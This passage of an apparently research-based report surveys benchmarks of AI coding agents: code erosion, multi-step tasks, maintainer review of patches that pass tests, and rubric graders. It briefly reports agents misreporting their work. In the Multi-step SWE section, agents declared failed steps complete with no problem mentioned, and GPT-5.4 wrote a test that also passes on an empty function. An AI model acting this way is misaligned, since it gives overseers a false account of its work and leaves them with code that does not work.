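Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 15 and 100 lines, and five functions with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 15 × 10 = 150. The small ones each have a mass of 4 × 5 = 20, for a total of 100. Erosion is 150/250 = 0.6.

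The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of a list of wasteful patterns. One such pattern is `a < b and b < c`, which Python programmers can shorten to `a < b < c`. A line that does both counts once. If a program of 1,000 lines has 250 wasteful lines and 200 duplicated ones, and 50 lines are both, its verbosity is (250 + 200 − 50)/1,000 = 0.4.

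### Few checkpoints solved, and code that gets worse

An agent solves a checkpoint if its program passes all the tests for that checkpoint and for every earlier one. Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models, and the best, GPT-5.5, solved 29 of 196 checkpoints (14.8%). No model solved any problem from beginning to end.

Newer models have barely raised this figure. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, the leaderboard of a company that helps fund the benchmark, included these results in November 2026. "New tests" leaves out the tests from earlier checkpoints, and "core tests" covers only behaviour that the specification states or shows:

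| Model and reasoning effort | All tests so far | New tests | Core tests | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 14.3% | 32.1% | 70.9% | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 27.6% | 71.9% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
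| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.4% | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The contrast with SWE-bench Verified, where Opus 5.5 resolves 89.4% of tasks, is striking, but poor design explains only part of it. Programs often fail tests at the first checkpoint, when there is no earlier design to cause problems. Averaged over the models in the paper, programs passed the core tests at 64.6% of first checkpoints, 2.5 times as often as they passed all the new tests, which implies that only about 26% passed everything. The hidden tests include many unusual inputs and error cases that the agent has to infer from the specification, and some of these tests may be too strict.

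By the last checkpoint, the share that passed all the new tests had fallen below 7%. Awkward code, harder specifications, and new features that depend on older ones that never worked may all have contributed to the drop. Giving agents a clean version of the earlier code for comparison would have separated these causes, but Orlanski and colleagues did not do this.

The measures of structure provide more direct evidence. Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions rose from 3.6 to 23.7. A growing program will contain more such functions, but erosion is a share, so growth alone does not raise it.

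In a problem called forge, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a `main()` function with 38 lines and a complexity of 13. By the eighth and last checkpoint, the function had 240 lines and a complexity of 92. The first version used Python's standard tool for reading command-line options. The last version parsed seven options by hand. Each option had two nearly identical branches, one for the form `--role admin` and another for `--role=admin`, so an eighth option would need two more.

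### The comparison with human projects

Orlanski and colleagues calculated the same measures for 473 open-source Python projects, from hobby code to major frameworks. They sampled up to 30 commits from each project's history. The average project had an erosion of 0.34 and a verbosity of 0.19, compared with 0.68 and 0.44 for the agents' code. Erosion varied little with popularity, ranging from 0.32 to 0.37 across four groups of projects sorted by GitHub stars.

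Erosion rose over time in 53% of the human projects that the researchers could compare, and verbosity rose in 68%, so agents and human projects differ fairly little in how often verbosity rises. Agents' erosion grew by 0.0264 per checkpoint, five times the median growth per sampled commit in human projects. But a checkpoint and a sampled commit are hardly equivalent, because a single checkpoint can double the size of an agent's small program, while a year of commits may change only a small part of a mature library.

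The agents also had no reason to care about structure. Their standard prompt told them to satisfy the specification completely and added, "That is all you need to do." Orlanski and colleagues tried two other prompts on three models. One listed bad habits to avoid, such as huge functions and heavy nesting, and the other required a plan before any code:

| Model | Prompt | Checkpoints solved | Erosion | Verbosity |
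|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Standard | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Habits to avoid | 11.2% | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Plan first | 8.2% | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Standard | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.4 | Habits to avoid | 9.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.4 | Plan first | 9.7% | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.5 | Standard | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5 | Habits to avoid | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
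| GPT-5.5 | Plan first | 8.2% | 0.29 | 0.25 |

The list of habits cut erosion by 34% to 58%, more than the "up to a third" in the paper's abstract. It brought erosion in code by GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 below the average for human projects, so part of the gap between agents and people comes from the agents' instructions. The prompts had less effect on the trend. Quality still tended to decline from one checkpoint to the next, although GPT-5.4's code improved with the list of habits.

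Neither prompt helped agents solve more checkpoints. GPT-5.5 solved 29 checkpoints without either prompt, 18 with the list and 16 with the plan. These are single runs on 36 problems, so chance could account for much of the difference, but there is no sign that the tidier code was easier to extend correctly.

### Does erosion predict later failure?

If erosion makes code harder to extend, agents should do worse at the checkpoint that follows a badly eroded one. In an appendix, Orlanski and colleagues report how strongly several measures correlate with the pass rate and the cost of the next checkpoint:

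| Measure of the current code | Correlation with next pass rate | Correlation with next cost |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | −0.018 | 0.167 |
| Share of duplicated lines | −0.042 | 0.114 |
| Wasteful patterns per line | −0.052 | 0.151 |
| Complexity of the most complex function | −0.117 | 0.356 |
| Lines of code | −0.212 | 0.502 |

Erosion and the two parts of verbosity each have almost no relationship with the next pass rate. The number of lines is a better predictor of both failure and cost, though it predicts failure only weakly. Changing the complexity threshold or the weight given to length did not change these results much.

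A correlation can miss a real effect when the problems differ greatly in difficulty, so an experiment that changes the structure directly is more informative. Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) ran such an experiment in *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, with four models on SlopCodeBench and two other benchmarks. Each time an agent changed its code, it received a report listing every changed function with a complexity above 6 and every changed line that its own tests did not run. Agents in the control group received only a general reminder to write clear, well-tested code.

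The reports kept erosion at or below 0.022 at every SlopCodeBench checkpoint. In the control group, final erosion ranged from 0.05 to 0.70, depending on the model. Yet the share of hidden tests that the final programs passed was 1.7 points lower with the reports (95% confidence interval −3.6 to +0.1). A second statistical analysis suggested a small loss.

Agents can lower erosion by splitting functions. In the worked example above, dividing the large function into two with a complexity of 8 each would reduce erosion from 0.6 to 0 without removing any decisions. Chapados and colleagues checked for this by merging helper functions used only once back into their callers. For three of the models, only 8% to 18% of the improvement on SlopCodeBench remained. The splits still had some value. The three models' code also had 14% to 21% fewer branches in total, and when the researchers read 20 of the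 largest reductions across their experiments, 17 had divided the code into parts with a clear purpose.

Chapados and colleagues expect simpler code to help in larger programs and over longer sequences of changes. Their experiment does not test this, but it is plausible, since an agent may be able to manage a few thousand lines even if it has organized them badly.

In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) gave agents the same tasks on clean and messy versions of six codebases. The two versions of each codebase behave identically but differ in how many warnings a code checker raises. Both researchers work for SonarSource, which makes the checker and would presumably have preferred a large effect. Over 660 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the clean versions and 92.1% on the messy ones.

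On the clean code, the agent read 7.1% fewer tokens and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. The drop in tokens came mostly from tasks that span several modules, where it read 10.7% fewer. On tasks centred on one dense function, cleaning had spread the logic over more functions, and the agent read slightly more.

Each pair shares the same architecture, so this experiment tests local tidiness, not architectural choices like those in the code search problem. Each task also has only one change. Still, the best evidence so far links messy code to higher costs for agents, not to more failures.

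Verbosity scores also depend on the current list of patterns, so comparisons between models are safe only within one version of the leaderboard. The paper describes 137 rules, while the leaderboard's website describes 341 patterns. With the same settings, an earlier version of the leaderboard from Snorkel AI gave GPT-5.5 a verbosity of 0.27 instead of 0.32, and Claude Opus 4.6 a verbosity of 0.32 instead of 0.44.

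### Longer chains of changes

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) sets much larger jobs than the small programs in SlopCodeBench. Its 69 tasks contain 574 steps in nine languages, with 5 to 15 steps per task and two to four hours for each. Some tasks begin with an empty folder and others with an existing project. In one, the agent writes an interpreter for version 5.1 of the Lua programming language and then upgrades it release by release to version 5.5. Lua 5.3 introduces a separate type for whole numbers, so an interpreter that stores every number the same way needs changes wherever it does arithmetic.

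Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 56.8% of the steps, but it completed all the steps of a task in only 18.5% of its attempts. Of the 69 tasks, 38 were never completed by any of the nine models. Upgrades like the Lua one were the hardest kind of task, with a completion rate of 2.9% across all models.

Across all models, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a success and 14.1% of those that followed a failure. Early mistakes must cause some of this gap, because most graders retest earlier behaviour and one unrepaired bug can make every later step fail. But differences in model ability and task difficulty could also produce a gap, even if no step affected the next, because strong models on easy tasks would pass most steps and weak models on hard tasks would fail most. Zeng and colleagues plan to separate the two explanations by starting each step from a correct reference solution.

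Many of the failures they examined have little to do with structure. In 52% of the failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no problem. Agents typically stopped once their own tests or the public ones passed. For a program that lays out web pages, Claude Fable 5.1 passed all the public tests, which included only 2 on floating elements, but failed on the hidden tests, which included 22. An agent that misreads a specification will write tests based on the same misreading, however well it organises the code.

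Two other benchmarks replay the history of real projects. In *SWE-Chain* (2026), the agent makes 155 upgrades to Python packages across successive releases, starting each from the code it produced for the previous one. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 60.8% of the tests for new behaviour and broke roughly one old test for every four new ones it passed. In *SWE-Milestone*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) grouped the commits of seven projects into 98 larger, interdependent goals. They report that scores fall from over 80% on isolated tasks to at most 38% when agents build on their own earlier work. Agents kept adding features at a steady rate but could not stop old behaviour from breaking.

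| Benchmark | First version of the code | Start of each later step | Measures structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | People's | No later steps | No |
| SlopCodeBench | The agent's | The agent's own code | Yes |
| Multi-step SWE | The agent's or people's | The agent's own code | No, apart from a few rules in the instructions |
| SWE-Chain | People's | The agent's own code | No |
| SWE-Milestone | People's | The agent's own code | No |

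A test that used to pass can fail because the code is so tangled that a change in one place breaks another, or because the agent was careless in clear code. The scores on SWE-Chain and SWE-Milestone count both kinds of failure the same way. They show that agents have trouble keeping a codebase working over many changes, but not how much of that trouble comes from the agents' own design choices.

### Choosing an architecture without having to extend it

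ProgramBench, which researchers at Meta, Stanford and Harvard developed, leaves the whole design to the agent. The agent receives a compiled program and its documentation, but not its source code, and has to write a program that behaves the same way. The 200 programs range from a small utility that runs a command whenever a file changes to the video tool FFmpeg. According to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, a mid-2026 summary of new benchmarks, no model had passed all the tests for any program. Claude Opus 4.7 passed at least 95% of the tests for 3% of the programs.

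Chapados and colleagues cite ProgramBench as evidence that agents favour large single-file programs over the more divided structure of good human code. This preference does not directly affect the score, because the tests compare only behaviour and the task ends when the program is finished. An agent that wrote FFmpeg as one file would score as well as one that divided it sensibly, provided both versions produced the same video.

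## What maintainers and rubrics find in patches that pass

A maintainer can refuse a patch that passes every test. The code may be hard to read, ignore the project's conventions or cause trouble that no test covers. Django's developers withdrew `distinct()` for the last of these reasons. To learn how often maintainers would refuse agents' patches, researchers have to show them the patches. METR did so in a March 2026 study, using patches for SWE-bench Verified.

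### Four maintainers and 296 patches

METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. Their projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, ranging from the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024) to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. By METR's counts for each model, 265 of the patches had passed the tests, so the other 31 are presumably the failed patches it used to look for false rejections. In its main analysis, METR assumes that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests.

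The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of the projects as they stood at the time of each issue. METR asked them to work as they normally would, with two exceptions. The projects' automated checks could not run on the old code, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, since nobody had told the agents to write good ones. For each patch, a maintainer either accepted it or requested changes and gave the main reason. The maintainer also estimated how far the patch had come towards a version fit to merge.

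METR did not tell maintainers who or what had written each patch. This matters because some maintainers judge AI contributions by their origin. Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, examined pull requests that maintainers had dismissed as low-quality AI output. Their reasons ranged from failed builds to "looks AI to me". In METR's study, a maintainer could still have identified a patch's origin by recognising a model's style or remembering the human fix.

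To gauge how strict the maintainers were, METR also had them review 47 of the human-written patches that the projects had originally merged. They accepted only 68%.

### Adjusting for strict reviewers

If maintainers refuse a third of the changes that their own projects merged, even excellent patches would fall well short of 100%. METR therefore compares each model with the human patches:

normalised acceptance rate = share of the model's patches accepted ÷ share of human patches accepted

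A model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 34/68, or 50%. Test scores don't need this adjustment because every human patch passes the tests.

Averaged over the five models, the resolve rate was 24.2 percentage points higher than the normalised acceptance rate and 34.9 points higher than the unnormalised rate. These gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks and that maintainers would have merged their patches for about 23%, or 33% after normalisation. Maintainers therefore accepted roughly 39% of the agents' passing patches, compared with 68% of the human ones. METR says about half of the passing patches would not be merged even after normalisation, but these averages imply 42%.

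The adjustment uses only 47 human patches, so the 68% figure has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. METR's confidence intervals do not include this error. The gap would be about 16 points if the true figure were 55% and about 30 points if it were 81%. The resolve rate exceeds the acceptance rate in both cases, but 24.2 points is only a rough estimate of the gap.

It is also unclear why the baseline is 68%. Reviewers differ in taste, and a project's standards may have risen since the original merge. METR's design cannot separate these explanations, because the two scikit-learn maintainers reviewed different patches and the other projects had one reviewer each. Dividing by 68% treats the refusals as noise that would affect good agent patches equally. If some reviewers recognised a human fix and accepted it for that reason, the baseline is too high and the adjusted gap is too large.

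The maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to a mergeable change. When METR repeated the analysis with this lower bar for success, the gap before normalisation fell from 34.9 points to 23.8. Nearly a third of the original gap therefore comes from patches that maintainers rejected but considered almost ready.

The normalised gap also varied by project, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn and 23.3 for Sphinx to 43.1 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so it is impossible to tell whether the project or the reviewer was unusually strict.

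### From poor style to failed fixes

The maintainers classified their reasons for refusing a patch. The mildest was poor code quality, which covers verbose code and departures from the project's standards. A more serious reason was that the patch broke other code, and the most serious was that it did not solve the reported problem. Patches refused for either of the last two reasons were wrong even though they passed the tests, so part of METR's gap is unrelated to design. Better tests could remove that part, but they would not prevent refusals for style.

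The mix of reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that failed to solve the problem. Claude Opus 4's patches were accepted only slightly more often than 3.7 Sonnet's, but many failed only on code quality where 3.7 Sonnet's had failed the tests. The acceptance rate does not show this improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

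METR also tested whether the gap was widening. Normalised acceptance rose 9.6 points per year more slowly than the resolve rate, with a standard error of 5.5 points, which is statistically significant only at the 10% level. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, which removes GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points per year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the gap appeared to be narrowing. The data are therefore much better evidence that a gap existed in 2024 and 2025 than that it was growing.

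METR also used the same reviews to estimate the length of task, in human working time, at which each model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant the maintainers' approval. Both estimates are rough, because Verified has few long tasks and OpenAI's reviewers guessed how long each task would take.

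### One review without a reply

The human patches had an advantage because many had already been reviewed and revised, while the agents had one attempt. With a comment such as "use the existing helper", the agents might have been able to fix some of their patches.

Other features of the study favoured the agents. Reviewers overlooked missing tests, and METR removed debugging files the agents had left behind. The maintainers did not have the projects' automated checks, so they may have missed some faults, but they may also have been more cautious. All the patches came from a single scaffold that was not tuned to each project's code style.

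METR objects to reading a score of 60% as a sign that an agent can take over 60% of a project's issues. It does not claim that benchmarks are useless for comparing models, and it does not claim to compare AI and human developers under equal conditions. It also does not claim that agents are incapable of passing review, and it expects better prompts to fix many of the problems with style and project standards.

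Two later results are relevant to how much feedback or instructions would help. In SWE-Shield, agents that received the project's design constraints and a chance to revise still violated many of them. In *Autonomous Code Review* (Shakhabov, 2026), GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed each other's patches for 12 issues, and the original model could then revise its work. None of the 40 completed runs changed from failing the tests to passing, or the reverse. This is weak evidence, because only four runs passed, the agents saw only the title for nine of the issues, and the reviewing model could not run any code. A maintainer's comments might be more useful, and they might improve a patch without changing its test results.

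METR suggests that the gap makes one of its earlier findings slightly less surprising. In early 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer to complete tasks when they used AI tools, even though agents could already pass the tests for around half of Verified. If much of the agents' working code was not fit to merge, developers would have had to spend time correcting it. The slowdown may no longer hold, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, describe the data from METR's follow-up as unreliable, mainly because many developers declined to take part if it meant working without AI.

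### Eighteen harder tasks

METR had compared tests with human review once before, on a smaller scale. In its *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib and 3 from the Python testing tool Hypothesis. The projects' developers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on each issue. Their changes averaged over 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the sample from Verified.

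The agent passed the human developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff, not the maintainers, then examined 15 of its patches and judged none of them fit to merge. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests:

| Problem | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function wrong or missing | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
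| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other code quality problems | 64% | 50% |

Problems other than those with core function were about as common among patches that passed as among those that failed, although four patches are too few to establish this. One task asked for a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting emoji and other symbols that consist of several characters. The human version calls the library's existing function for counting such symbols, while the agent wrote its own helper, which finds and stores every boundary between them.

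Reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch mergeable, about a third of the time the original work took. So an agent's patch could save a developer time even if no maintainer would accept it as it is. Much of the remaining work was tests and documentation, for which stdlib and Hypothesis have stricter standards than many projects.

### Merge standards and 2026 models

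The closest thing to a replication with newer models is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Maintainers write down in advance what would make them accept or refuse a change, and programs and model judges apply these criteria, so maintainers don't review each patch themselves. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks created by more than 20 maintainers from 36 projects, each of whom spent over 40 hours per task.

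Some criteria are blockers, meaning that failing one would stop a merge. A patch that fails any blocker scores 0. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all criteria that it meets. Ordinary tests check behaviour, and shell commands run the project's own build and style checks. The grader runs the agent's own tests on the original faulty code, where they must fail. Another check limits which files the patch may change and by how much. A model judges readability and design.

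In one task, the agent has to send all warnings in a C++ program through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. The maintainer requires a single call for each warning, even if it has several lines. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly used the new function for the first line and wrote the remaining lines directly to `std::cerr`, the program's error output. Users see the same text either way, so a test of the output would pass. But if a developer later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the message will be split between the file and the screen.

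At launch in June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the best score on all three sets of tasks, with 51.8% on the full 150 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks and stricter criteria in October. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 45.5% on it, GPT-6 Astra scores 42.8%, and the next model, Grok 4.7, scores 28.6%. No patch can earn more than 100%, so Opus 5.5 must have cleared every blocker in at least 45.5% of its runs. Current models therefore fairly often produce changes that meet a maintainer's written conditions for merging, even on hard tasks.

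These figures cannot show whether METR's gap has closed, because the tasks differ and FrontierCode has no score for unassisted human contributors. In 80% of the version 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged. Cognition attributes many of the differences to edge cases it found in audits. Some accepted human changes might therefore fail the benchmark's criteria, much as METR's reviewers rejected a third of the human patches.

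One maintainer's impression of one project suggests that the quality of AI patches has improved since the models METR studied. de Icaza (2026), in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, estimates that AI plays some part in 80% of the pull requests to the terminal library SwiftTerm, and reports that AI fixes went from plainly wrong to roughly right within a year.

### Merge decisions on GitHub

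Real merge decisions look more favourable to agents than METR's reviews. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that projects merged 71.48% of 33,596 pull requests by agents, though only 43.04% of those by GitHub's Copilot. But people chose which tasks to give these agents, could discard poor patches instead of submitting them, and could have the agent revise a patch during review. The merge rate also depends on things other than patch quality. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) found that timing and workflow problems, as well as failed tests and incomplete fixes, left agents' fixes unmerged.

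Even merged patches may need fixes later. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by agents and compared them with human ones in the same projects. The odds that a merged change later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for humans. If 10% of human changes needed a fix, about 15% of agents' changes would. At the time of the merge, the changes that later needed a fix looked almost the same as the rest, so reviewers had little warning.

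### SWE Atlas: rubrics for three kinds of work

METR's method needs maintainers to review every patch by every new model, which is too slow and expensive for routine testing. A rubric, or written list of criteria, lets experts record their judgement once. *SWE Atlas*, which Scale AI published in May 2026, uses rubrics for work that ordinary issue benchmarks mostly leave out. It has 284 tasks from 18 open-source projects:

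| Kind of task | Tasks | What the agent does | What it needs to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codebase questions | 124 | Explains how a program works, often after running it | Every criterion in the rubric |
| Test writing | 90 | Writes tests for a behaviour described in words | An accurate list of its tests, tests that detect disabled code, and every required criterion |
| Refactoring | 70 | Reorganises code without changing what it does | Old and hidden tests still pass, no edits to test files, and every required criterion |

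Software engineers wrote the tasks and an average of 10 to 17 criteria for each. Three other experts then reviewed them, and the team removed any criterion that at least two reviewers considered invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive. Each criterion is a yes-or-no question, such as whether the agent moved a duplicated function into a shared package. Claude Opus 4.5 answers the questions one by one and has instructions not to add its own opinion of the code.

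When the task is to write tests, a program also checks that the agent's tests pass on the working code and fail when the function under test is replaced with an empty version. In one task, GPT-5.4 had to test a function that processes incoming mail in paperless-ngx, a document manager. It chose a case in which all the messages had already been read, so the function correctly returned 0 and changed nothing. The empty version does the same, so the tests passed on it too.

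These are the results for three of the models, each in its own company's scaffold. The last column gives the share of tasks that the model passed in all three attempts:

| Model | Questions | Test writing | Refactoring | Overall | All three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 40.8% | 44.4% | 44.3% | 43.5% | 29.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.3% | 38.5% | 48.6% | 41.9% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.0% | 31.2% | 33.8% | 25.2% | 13.9% |

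The refactoring tasks show most clearly what a rubric adds. Eight models running in the same simple scaffold would each have passed 60% to 80% of these tasks if only the tests counted. With the rubrics, they scored 10.0% to 38.6%. Agents often created the new shared code but left old copies behind or missed places that needed to use it. One task in k6, a tool for testing websites under load, was to replace a two-step procedure with one function and delete the old code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the function but kept the old code. It also failed a hidden test because the new function repeated work instead of storing the result.

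The instructions explicitly asked for the old code to be removed, so leaving it in place is not a matter of taste. A refactoring rubric therefore largely measures whether the agent followed instructions. METR's maintainers also rejected patches for breaking conventions that no issue mentioned.

### How far to trust a model judge

Scale AI compared three models' judgments with people's on 200 individual criteria. Cohen's kappa was 0.88 for Opus 4.5, 0.84 for GPT-5 and 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro. If yes and no are equally common, a kappa of 0.88 corresponds to agreement on 94% of the criteria. The responses being judged came from Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, so both were partly judging their own work.

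Even a small error rate adds up when a patch has to meet every criterion. Suppose a patch meets ten required criteria, and the judge has a 6% chance of wrongly answering "no" to each. If the errors are independent, the patch passes with probability 0.94¹⁰, or about 54%. In practice, errors probably cluster in a few ambiguous criteria, which would make the loss smaller. Still, a kappa of 0.88 for single criteria does not mean that the final verdicts are equally reliable.

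Repeating the judgement would not reveal such errors, because a judge that misapplies a criterion will usually misapply it again. When Opus 4.5 graded the same 30 answers five times, it reached the same verdict every time on 99.2% of the 510 criteria. Comparing different judges is more informative. Across 1,306 criteria, agreement between pairs of newer models, measured by kappa, was 0.74 to 0.84.

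Judging is harder when the criteria are general. SWE-Shield's verifier, which also had to decide whether a constraint applied to a patch, agreed with experts on only 80.8% of patches. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) uses a model to rate each patch from 0 to 2 for clarity, design and fit with the repository, in three separate trials. A 0 means the patch has a defect serious enough to block a merge. The researchers drop any task whose reference patch fails the same check. This keeps agents from being graded on criteria that even the reference patch does not meet, but a strict judge could remove many tasks.

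Vrdoljak and colleagues took a more cautious approach with ExpertCrowd-SWE. They also started from the question "would you merge it?", but turned nearly all of their criteria into checks that a program can run. Model judges decide only 0.85% of the benchmark's total weight because they may be biased or unreliable. A patch scores 0 if it breaks a condition that no maintainer would compromise on, such as leaving the project's own tests alone. For 35 of the 100 tasks, the team also wrote a different valid solution and made sure that the grader accepts it. This makes the grading more reliable, but the score leaves out some of what a maintainer sees in the code.

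### Choosing among proposals

The management tasks in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark OpenAI published in 2025, test technical judgement without grading code. The model reads several freelancers' proposals for solving a problem and picks one. It earns credit if the real manager chose the same proposal.

This is as easy to run and as repeatable as a test, because the grader only compares two choices. It also covers some design decisions that issue benchmarks leave out, such as the one Django's reviewers made when they compared three ways of removing duplicate options and chose `Exists()`.

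However, the answer key is one manager's decision. A model that prefers a different proposal loses the point, even if the two are about equally good or the manager chose badly. METR's reviewers disagreed with a third of their projects' past decisions, so disagreeing with a single manager is weak evidence of poor judgement. The format also supplies the alternatives, so it doesn't test whether a model can come up with them. Live-SWE-agent, which repeated the withdrawn `distinct()` fix, might have picked `Exists()` from a list, but it failed to come up with that solution itself. Random guessing also earns some credit, such as 25% on average when there are four proposals.

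### Tests, rubrics, judges and reviewers compared

| Grader | Cost | Repeatability | Agreement with people | What it can register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Low once the tests exist, a few seconds per patch | Very high | METR's maintainers accepted about 39% of agents' passing patches and 68% of human ones | Behaviour, including speed and security if someone writes tests for them |
| Rubric with specific criteria, applied by a model | High for each task (over 40 hours in FrontierCode), then low for each patch | Same verdict in five runs on 99.2% of criteria in SWE Atlas | Kappa of 0.88 on single criteria in SWE Atlas | Any quality that the rubric's author foresaw |
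| Model judge with general criteria | Low for each task and each patch | Likely to vary more, hence repeated trials or votes | 80.8% of patches in SWE-Shield | Clarity, design and fit, including faults that nobody foresaw |
| Maintainers | High for every patch | Unknown, as no two of METR's reviewers judged the same patch | They accepted 68% of patches that their projects had merged | Anything a reader can notice, including unwritten conventions |

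The agreement figures are not directly comparable. A kappa for single criteria measures how well a judge applies a written rule, whereas METR's 68% measures agreement on whole patches, judged without one. A rubric can therefore produce much more consistent verdicts than maintainers do, even if it omits something maintainers would care about.

Patches still need tests even when maintainers have merged them. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged fixes that agents had written to make programs faster. Only 18 clearly sped up the main workload, and 9 brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Further tests showed that 14 of the 30 changed the program's behaviour in a way the description did not mention. Of the 28 fixes that came with tests, 17 had tests that also passed on the old, slow code. Reviewers can rarely tell how fast code will run by reading it, but a program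 can measure its speed.

Such qualities can also be far worse than a pass rate suggests when they are measured directly. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code quality, describes a benchmark of 450 tasks built from 150 real security flaws. The strongest of six leading agents wrote code that was both functional and secure for 25.1% of the tasks.

Some things reviewers look for are not in the patch. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Roy, 2026) surveyed 239 people with experience of code review. Most did not reject AI contributions as such. How much effort a review took depended on whether the contributor explained the reasons for the change, had checked it beyond the automatic tests, answered questions and would maintain the code after the merge. An agent on a benchmark submits its patch and stops, so a grader that sees only the patch cannot tell whether anyone would do these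 things.
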